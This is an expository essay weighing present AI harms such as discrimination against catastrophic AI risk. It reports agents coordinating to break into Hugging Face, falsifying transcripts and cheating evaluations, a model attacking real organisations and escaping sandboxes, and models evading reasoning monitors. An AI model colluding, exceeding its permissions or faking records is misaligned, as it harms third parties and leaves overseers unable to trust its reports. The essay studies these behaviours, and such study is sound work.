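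Much of the objection still holds. The tools that police forces, landlords and welfare offices buy have not improved just because frontier models have, and a buyer who has read about AI agents hacking companies may trust a weak product too much. Asking whether a product works before asking whether it is fair would have helped people such as Russell. Regulators can also ask frontier developers whether their safeguards work. A developer that relies on software to catch misbehaving agents should have to show how many it catches, including agents that are trying to avoid detection.

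## The evidence behind each agenda

Researchers can often count the people a biased system has harmed. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so people who want to prevent one rely on evidence from smaller incidents, tests and forecasts. The evidence on broader harms also has gaps, mostly because many of the counts include only harms that somebody noticed and reported.

### Studies of discrimination

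In 2019 Patrick Grother and colleagues at NIST published the best-known test of bias in face recognition. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people and counted false positives, where the software mistakes one person for another. When the software compared one photograph with one other, as at a passport gate, many algorithms made this error 10 to 100 times more often for some groups than for others. Rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. When the software searched a large gallery for a single face, as in Osorio's case, African American women had the highest rates. The gap was avoidable, since some algorithms from Asian developers made no more errors on Asian faces than on white ones. The fairest search algorithms were also among the most accurate.

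NIST knew who was in each photograph and gave every algorithm the same images, so there is little doubt about the error rates. These error rates do not measure how many people the police wrongly arrest, which also depends on the product, the quality of the picture and what the detective does next.

Face recognition has become more accurate since 2019, but some systems that police use still have large gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. In December 2025 the British government released the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the software that searches the UK's national police database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. A stricter setting greatly reduced the gap but produced fewer leads. According to *The Guardian*,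 police chiefs adopted the stricter setting and then reversed the decision after forces complained.

The other landmark of 2019, a paper in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, used a hospital's records to study the commercial software that picked out patients for a programme of extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, by about $1,800 a year per patient in this hospital. As a result, at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the software's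 manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which cut the bias by 84%.

The software predicted costs about equally well for both races, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy would have passed it. The fault was in using cost as a stand-in for medical need. A chatbot that learns to flatter has a similar fault, because its training uses people's approval as a stand-in for good answers. Obermeyer's team could find the problem because they had both the scores and the medical records of the same patients, which outsiders rarely get.

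In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency-room cases, changing only the description of the patient. The models recommended mental health assessments for some gay and transgender patients six to seven times as often as the doctors on the team thought necessary. They also suggested advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

In 2025, Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men overall, but scored Black men lower. They estimated that this would change an applicant's chance of getting hired by one to three percentage points. The effect on one application is small, but an employer that uses the same model for every vacancy repeats it each time. Human reviewers may not correct the bias. When Kyra Wilson and colleagues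 had 528 people choose job candidates with advice from a simulated AI, the participants largely followed its racial preferences, and did so about 90% of the time when the bias was severe.

Because these experiments varied only the name or description, they can establish that this caused the difference. They don't show how many employers or hospitals use models this way, or whether an applicant would have done better with a human recruiter, who may discriminate too.

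### Counts of abusive imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it taken down, found 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Its analysts placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. They examined each video, so the total is a reliable minimum. Some of the rise may come from analysts searching more, but that could hardly account for a 260-fold increase.

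Surveys and random samples can reach cases that nobody reported. In February 2026 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated from a survey in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children there had had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that, of the 4.6 million Grok had posted, about 3 million were sexualised and about 23,000 appeared to show children.

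Counts of reports are easy to misread. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for abuse reports, received about 67,000 reports connected to generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which found abusive images in data it had collected to train models. Most of the increase therefore came from one company scanning existing material, so the 2025 total is weak evidence of how much new imagery people made with AI.

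### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, has the same weakness. Members of the public submit cases, mostly from news stories, and editors check them. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 233 new incidents for 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

A case appears only if somebody noticed the harm, connected it to AI and told a journalist, and somebody else then submitted the story. Osorio sued after finding out that software had picked him, but an applicant who receives a form letter usually doesn't know whether a person or a program rejected her. Stories in English or about famous companies are more likely to get in, as are harms that leave evidence, such as a fake video. Deaths that families blame on chatbots often become known through lawsuits, which most families never bring.

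The databases also count incidents without measuring how much AI is used. Entries may rise because AI systems became more dangerous, because more people used them or because editors wanted more stories about AI, and the total doesn't show which. The databases are useful for proving that a type of failure happens and for comparing cases, as Raji and colleagues did with 283 failures, but they are a poor guide to rates or trends.

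Incidents inside AI companies pass through a narrower filter still, because outsiders may hear of them only if the company chooses to tell.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident. Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

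OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to break into a piece of software on its own, but mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents on a shared system, and started leaving each other messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been using the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

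The agents had already worked out how to produce the code that would prove success. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. At least one refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious.

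In at least 96 of the transcripts, the agent faked records of what it had done. These were small trials of a technique for fooling the scorer, and METR found no reasoning about hiding the records from people. Still, the technique would also mislead a human investigator who trusted the transcripts.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate, break out of their restrictions and tamper with records without anyone asking them to. It also suggests that an AI could attack someone without hostile intentions, since these agents were trying to get a passing score. It does not show how often such things happen. The terms of the investigation excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done something worse and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI chose the period under study and could redact non-public information, although METR reports that all important redactions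 were mentioned. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they reviewed the transcripts using AI tools they describe as often unreliable.

A second incident that summer involved Claude Mythos 5, a model from a different company, Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave it a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of those runs, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install.

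Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on weak grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people, so a mistaken belief that nothing was real can be only part of the explanation. Models from other developers gave similar but weaker results.

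### Tests of what models can do

Tests let researchers repeat a situation and compare models, which they cannot do with an accident. Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure what it tends to do when it is not pushed toward a particular behavior.

AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, is of the first sort. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, and AISI built it without deliberately including a way to break in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in earlier tests. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

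The network had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier starting point than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects better tools, bigger budgets or human help to improve them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

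Success on a test like this is fairly good evidence of ability, provided the evaluators rule out cheating. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating. When asked afterwards, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, and the more capable ones were no more likely to cheat.

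Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons have another limit. Nobody can ethically continue them until a weapon is made, so evaluators use substitutes, such as asking experts to rate plans that people write with a model's help. In one of Anthropic's exercises, no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next danger threshold, but asks what score would have changed the company's mind.

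### Tests of what models tend to do

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for cybersecurity, in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. The model could complete most of the tasks only by getting out. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

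Another Anthropic test, Siren, gave the models routine tasks and put useful but forbidden resources within reach. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused them in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7% and the newer models in between 0.6% and 1.6%. The two tests rank the models in the same order but give quite different percentages, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often a customer's agent will break its rules. Stating the rules explicitly made the models less likely to try to break them.

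Anthropic may have mostly fixed the problem, or the newer model may have become better at recognising tests. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in an AISI test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's documentation. Investigators examined the model's internal states during audits and, in 43% of the transcripts, connected its awareness of a test to a substantive choice it made, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether the awareness made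 the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Other researchers have found evidence that models can behave either better or worse in tests than in real use. In 2025 Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and OpenAI suppressed a model's awareness of testing and saw more misbehaviour, which suggests that this awareness had improved its behaviour. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a recent study in which models that reasoned a lot about how they were being scored respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) explores the possibility that models sometimes break rules because they infer that testers want to see this. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. Scores may therefore be more useful for ranking models than for predicting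 how often each will misbehave.

Some evaluators have decided that test results are too uncertain to use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside organisation declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take misbehaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

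Developers combine such results into an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophe from misalignment is unlikely. Its eight claims include that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Engineers argue that a bridge is safe in a similar way, but they can draw on evidence from many past collapses. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken several of the claims.

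### Forecasts

Forecasts are the only evidence that gives a probability for catastrophe itself. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. On the main question, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Only about 15% of those invited took part.

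In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-term predictions. After months of written debate, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The superforecasters' record gives some weight to their estimate of extinction risk, but their accuracy may not carry over to AI. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The institute later found no clear connection between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how much long-term danger they expected, so the experts' better forecast about mathematics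 does not show that their estimate of extinction risk is right.

Individual estimates are higher. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. He gave the estimate in response to the public resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon. The newspaper's summary gave the period as "this decade", which would leave about four years.

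These estimates cover different periods. The researchers' survey set no date, the tournament ran to 2100, and Hubinger spoke of ten years. If the risk stayed constant, a 10% chance per decade would compound to about 54% by 2100, over 140 times the superforecasters' figure. Hubinger may well think the risk is concentrated in the next few years, but the gap is very large on any reasonable assumption.

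People inside the companies have seen models that outsiders have not, which is a reason to listen to them, but they may have taken the job because they were already worried. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against past cases, and people disagree about how much such forecasts should guide decisions. The forecasts are good evidence that many informed people consider the danger real, but weak evidence of how large it is.

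### What experts agree on

The *International AI Safety Report* is the main attempt to set out what experts agree on. Governments at the first AI safety summit in 2023 commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio leads it. The second full edition appeared in February 2026, without the support of the United States.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 treats several broader harms as established. People use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, though systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. Criminals also use AI in cyberattacks. On biological weapons, the report records that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help. On loss of control, it concludes that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant ways, and that experts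 disagree widely about the likelihood. According to the report, models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

The second edition concentrates on risks from the most capable general-purpose systems and, unlike the first, has no chapter on bias. The evidence on discrimination is still some of the strongest on any AI harm, but a government that reads only the second edition could miss it. The judgement on loss of control also predates the break-in at Hugging Face.

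The first edition described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt rules that turn out to be useless, while those that wait may be unprepared or too late to act.

### Whether to wait for proof

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the 2023 extinction statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues question how a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Species have driven others extinct through competition for resources, hunting and over-consumption, or changes to the environment, and they conclude that AI does none of these to people. AI also depends on humans for electricity, chips and repairs, so a system that killed us would cut off its own supplies. To do without us, it would need automated mines, factories, power plants and shipping. These would take a long time to build, and people could step in at each stage. Richards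 and colleagues accept that extinction is possible and support some research on it, but argue that it should not be a global priority without a realistic path to it.

People who prioritize catastrophic risks reply that proof would come only when a catastrophe happened. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit that works on large-scale AI risks, told the L.A. Times that "we can't afford to wait until we see more signs of increasing capabilities". Taken alone, that reasoning would justify precautions against any imaginable disaster, so it also needs evidence that this danger, unlike the others, is getting closer.

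In 2026, AI agents showed some of the steps towards loss of control when they coordinated in large numbers, got out of their restrictions and falsified records. They did not show the later steps. The agents could not keep running without OpenAI's computers, and their attack lost momentum when many of their runs ended. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. AI systems did not gain control of mines or power stations in 2026, so their dependence on people still counts against a quick extinction. It counts for much less against other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, which would need a person with a laboratory but no automated economy.

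Richards and colleagues expect that a superintelligence would protect people because it would see how much it needs them. The July agents give reason to doubt this, because some of them crashed their own runs in experiments that helped the group. A more capable system might plan further ahead, but nobody has shown that it must.

The argument about checkpoints was right that warnings would come first. But it also depended on people seeing the warnings and acting on them, and OpenAI's staff failed to see them for two months. That assumption is becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's pre-release tests that many properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors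 that read its reasoning in some tests, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Informed people still draw different conclusions. Business Today reports that one contributor to *MIT Technology Review* sees no realistic way for AI with present-day capabilities to kill everyone, while another notes that some developments people once dismissed as speculative have become plausible. Both can be right, because the first is describing today's systems and the second is describing a trend.

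In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If agents become better at hiding what they do, the number of known incidents could fall while the danger grows. A year with fewer known incidents than 2026 would be reassuring only if investigators could still tell what the agents were doing.

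## How certain harms are weighed against uncertain catastrophes

A government that stockpiles vaccines for a pandemic that may never come has less to spend on people who are ill today. Economists and risk managers usually compare such losses by multiplying the size of each by its probability. People in the two AI agendas disagree about whether this method works when the loss is human extinction and nobody knows the probability.

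### The expected-loss rule

The *expected loss* from a danger is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives the example of a chatbot with a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice, where the average legal claim costs $500,000, so the expected loss is $5,000 per consultation. Most consultations lead to no claim, but a clinic that runs thousands of them should budget about $5,000 for each.

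Kasirzadeh points out that people also use "risk" to mean an unwanted event, its cause, or its probability alone. One person may call extinction a small risk, meaning that it is unlikely, while another who accepts the same numbers may call it an enormous risk, meaning that even a small chance of losing everybody is a large expected loss.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems already in use are certain to kill 1 million people over the next ten years, and that a catastrophe in the same period would kill all 8 billion. The expected losses are equal when the probability of the catastrophe is 1 million divided by 8 billion, which is 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000. If the probability is higher, the catastrophe has the larger expected loss. Few forecasters in the debate give a lower probability. Even the superforecasters' median works out to about 0.05% per decade if the risk stays constant, which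 is four times the break-even point.

The example is simple because both harms are deaths. Most broader AI harms don't kill anyone, so comparing them with a catastrophe requires an exchange rate between, say, a death and two weeks in jail for somebody else's crime. US agencies have a standard dollar value for a death, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to their lives. They have no such value for a wrongful arrest, and many people would object to one.

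### What extra effort achieves

The problem with the largest expected loss is not always the best place to spend additional money. If the catastrophe in the example has a probability of 0.1%, its expected loss is 8 million lives, eight times the certain harm. But suppose a given budget could either cut that probability by a hundredth, to 0.099%, or cut the certain harm by a tenth. The first option would save 80,000 lives in expectation and the second 100,000, so the money would be better spent on the certain harm. The two options would be equal if the safety programme were slightly more effective and cut the probability by an eightieth.

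The choice therefore depends heavily on how much each programme achieves, and researchers know far more about this for the broader harms. Obermeyer's team could measure how much its change to the hospital software reduced the bias, but nobody has measured how much any safety project reduces the chance of catastrophe.

The 80,000 lives are also an average, because the safety programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 8 billion people and otherwise saves nobody. Road safety also works by slightly reducing each person's risk, but the risks to millions of drivers are largely independent, so a good programme is almost sure to save some of them. A funder who wants to be confident of having helped somebody has a reason to work on the certain harm, even if the expected numbers are the same. The best reply is that this confidence benefits only the funder, since someone exposed to both dangers just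 wants the largest reduction in their own chance of dying.

### "Big bang, low bar"

Before comparing programmes, people have to decide whether a danger deserves attention at all. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial against talk of AI doomsday, which he thinks overlooked this principle.

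His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The cold had damaged the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had predicted the problem six months earlier and argued for hours against launching in freezing weather. A NASA manager asked them, "When do you want me to launch—next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

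Price suggests that commercial aviation may be a better comparison for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk of a serious accident is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity.

An airline's risk is per flight, but Price does not specify whether the limit for AI applies to each model, each year or the whole enterprise. His principle is a good reason to keep studying a danger, but not enough to put that danger first in the budget. A 1 in 10 million chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 lives. A danger could be hundreds of times more likely than Price's limit and still have a smaller expected loss than the certain harm in the example.

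Price also argues that people who want to dismiss an existential risk need a much stronger case than people who want to look into it, because wrongly dismissing one would be the worst mistake of all. Similarly, hospitals admit many people who turn out not to have had heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous, and criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

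### Probabilities nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have no sound way to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents involving similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact, though nobody has observed one, because they have seen thousands of smaller impacts and can use physics to extrapolate. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and experienced forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more.

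A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate the probability of rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who always gives an event's true probability with one who does the same but never answers below 1%. They calculate that it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore overestimate rare disasters by orders of magnitude without anyone being able to tell. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters do overestimate these risks, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

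They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and a guess is not enough. They instead favor policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

The best reply is that governments cannot avoid the question, because, as Price points out, doing nothing about a danger is also a choice. Risk managers routinely work with rough and disputed probabilities. The *Challenger* engineers, for example, had no large trials to draw on. A government that ignores AI catastrophe because the probability is unknown behaves as it would if the probability were very low. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier address, wrote that uncertainty "cuts both ways", so policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be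 high. He also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would make existential risk worse, as they had claimed, if nobody can forecast that risk.

This reply shows that governments need some estimate, but not which estimate is right. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million. A one-in-a-million chance is an expected loss of 8,000, less than a hundredth of the certain harm in the example. Track records cannot show which probability is closer to the truth. The uncertainty is a good reason to study the danger and take cheap precautions, but a weak reason to impose expensive restrictions.

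In a 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept the expected-loss rule for pandemics but object to extending it to extinction by AI, because the probability there has so little basis. They also argue that society spends far too little on preventing catastrophes. A 2019 report estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for pandemics for $1–2 per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since 2009, and governments never carried out most of them.

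### Tiny chances of vast losses

A different objection is that the expected-loss rule would let absurdly improbable dangers dominate every decision. The standard illustration is *Pascal's mugging*, a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Nick Bostrom later turned into a dialogue. In Bostrom's version (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. He claims to have magical powers and offers to repay Pascal in extra days of happy life. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, and puts the chance that the mugger will deliver on any promise, however large, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal can therefore expect to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one, and he hands over the wallet.

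In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, once Pascal fixes the probability that the mugger will keep his promise, the mugger can persuade him by naming a large enough reward. Richards and colleagues think arguments about AI extinction work similarly. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, it outweighs everything else at any probability above zero. They observe that people don't act this way. Governments spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids, even though one could wipe out humanity, because a large impact is so unlikely.

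Price replies that the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe are "very far from tiny". The stakes in the example are also limited, while the mugger's argument depends on a reward that can grow without limit. If only people alive today count, the worst possible loss is 8 billion lives, and at Pascal's odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion the expected loss is less than a millionth of one life.

Some theorists would ignore probabilities below a certain size, but that has strange results too. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one serious flaw. Tomi Francis's *Summary* of their paper gives an example. You have one year to live, and you can swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9% and otherwise kills you immediately. A second ticket raises the prize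 to 100 years and cuts your chance of survival to 99.8%, a third raises it to 1,000 years, and so on. Each ticket looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them your chance of survival is less than 1 in a billion trillion. You must either refuse a tenfold gain at some point because of a tiny extra risk, accept almost certain death, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

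Pascal's mugging is therefore a puzzle for anyone who makes decisions under uncertainty, including people who want to ignore small risks, and not a special weakness of the case for preventing AI catastrophe. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), a paper on the risks of physics experiments, suggests that before anyone is swayed by a frightening product of probability and impact, they should have a lower limit for the probability, an upper limit for the impact, and a survey of other dangers that might score as high. For AI catastrophe, the upper limit is easy to set if only living people count, and pandemics and nuclear war are obvious dangers to compare it with. But we lack a lower limit for the probability, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection again.

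### Counting future generations

The stakes become almost limitless if future people count. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory, quotes Bostrom's estimate that future civilisation might support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. He argued that, even if this estimate had only a 1% chance of being correct, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth vastly more than a billion lives. On that basis, no harm to people today could outweigh even a tiny reduction in that risk.

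Many people reject the premise, because someone who never exists misses nothing. Even some longtermists think governments should not rely on it. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley point out that it would justify cutting pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters would never accept.

Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophe does not depend on counting future generations. They consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They think these measures would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the world's population is under 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of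 dying in such a catastrophe. The measures would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years because the benefit comes later. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the measures would be worth the money even if only those people were counted.

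The figure of 0.1 points is the authors' judgement, though the measures would still break even at about 0.06. Only about $10 billion of the costs they list is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemics. On their assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. It is easy to believe the money could achieve a reduction that small, but nobody could check whether it had.

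Leaving out future generations also makes it less important whether AI could kill everyone. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out nuclear war as a way for AI to cause extinction because there are not enough usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. If only living people count, a disaster that killed 5 billion would be more than half as bad as extinction. Extinction could be far worse if future generations count too, because the survivors of a war could rebuild and have descendants.

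### Who has the stronger claim

Expected-loss calculations usually count every life equally. Some philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called *prioritarianism*, and the AI ethics agenda also tends to give extra weight to people who are badly off.

In the example, if all the victims of the certain harm belong to the worst-off tenth of humanity, and a death in that group counts ten times as much as any other, the break-even probability rises from 0.0125% to about 0.066%. The increase is less than tenfold because an AI catastrophe would also kill the 800 million people in that tenth, and their deaths would carry the same extra weight. If the extra weight applied only to the certain harm, the break-even probability would rise to 0.125%. When it applies to both, the break-even probability never exceeds 0.125%, however much weight the worst-off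 receive.

In smaller catastrophes, poor and disabled people would probably suffer most, because rich countries can buy vaccines and generators first and a long blackout is most dangerous for people who depend on medical equipment. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who is sceptical of forecasts of AI extinction, observes in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions. She compares them to the public before the 2008 financial crisis, when bankers gambled mostly with other people's money and homes. People worried about catastrophe and people worried about discrimination can both make this complaint.

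Priority for the worst-off has a larger effect on where extra effort should go. The safety programme would save 80,000 lives in expectation, 8,000 of them in the worst-off tenth. The programme against the certain harm would save 100,000, all in that group. If lives in that group count ten times as much, the benefit of the second programme goes from slightly larger than the first's to more than six times as large. This is a strong argument for spending on present harms, though it depends on the invented figures for what each programme achieves.

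Another objection is that people whom AI is harming now have a stronger claim than people whom it might harm later. If the police wrongly jail someone, the people responsible owe that person compensation, regardless of the expected losses from other harms. The reply is that this duty falls on whoever did the wrong and doesn't settle how a government should divide its budget for preventing new harms. Neither kind of harm that the budget is meant to prevent has happened yet, and almost everyone who would die in an AI catastrophe within ten years is alive today.

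The case for helping present victims is stronger if people already know who is in danger. If the certain harm threatens a group of 100 million people, saving 100,000 of them reduces each member's chance of dying by 1 in 1,000, while the safety programme reduces everyone's by only 1 in 100,000. Someone who thinks large individual claims should come before the total benefit could reasonably help the group first. If the certain harm could strike anybody, saving 100,000 people reduces each person's chance of dying by only 1 in 80,000, and the argument is much weaker.

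### Catastrophe by accumulation

These comparisons treat each harm as either limited or catastrophic, but Kasirzadeh argues that limited harms can add up to a catastrophe. She calls the usual picture *decisive* risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or a permanent collapse. For example, a superintelligent system with a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, might take over computers, factories and power supplies, becoming harder to stop with each gain. In *accumulative* risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some further event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Climate change is somewhat similar because it builds up from emissions that each do little harm.

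The process begins with a local disturbance, such as a software fault or a wave of fake recordings. It spreads through existing connections, much as the failure of one power station can overload others. It may grow as it spreads, because other systems rely on the faulty output or because people respond in ways that make the problem worse. A government might increase surveillance, for instance, provoke resistance, and respond with more surveillance. Meanwhile, society gets worse at correcting its mistakes. Eventually it reaches a threshold where a shock it could once have absorbed causes it to collapse.

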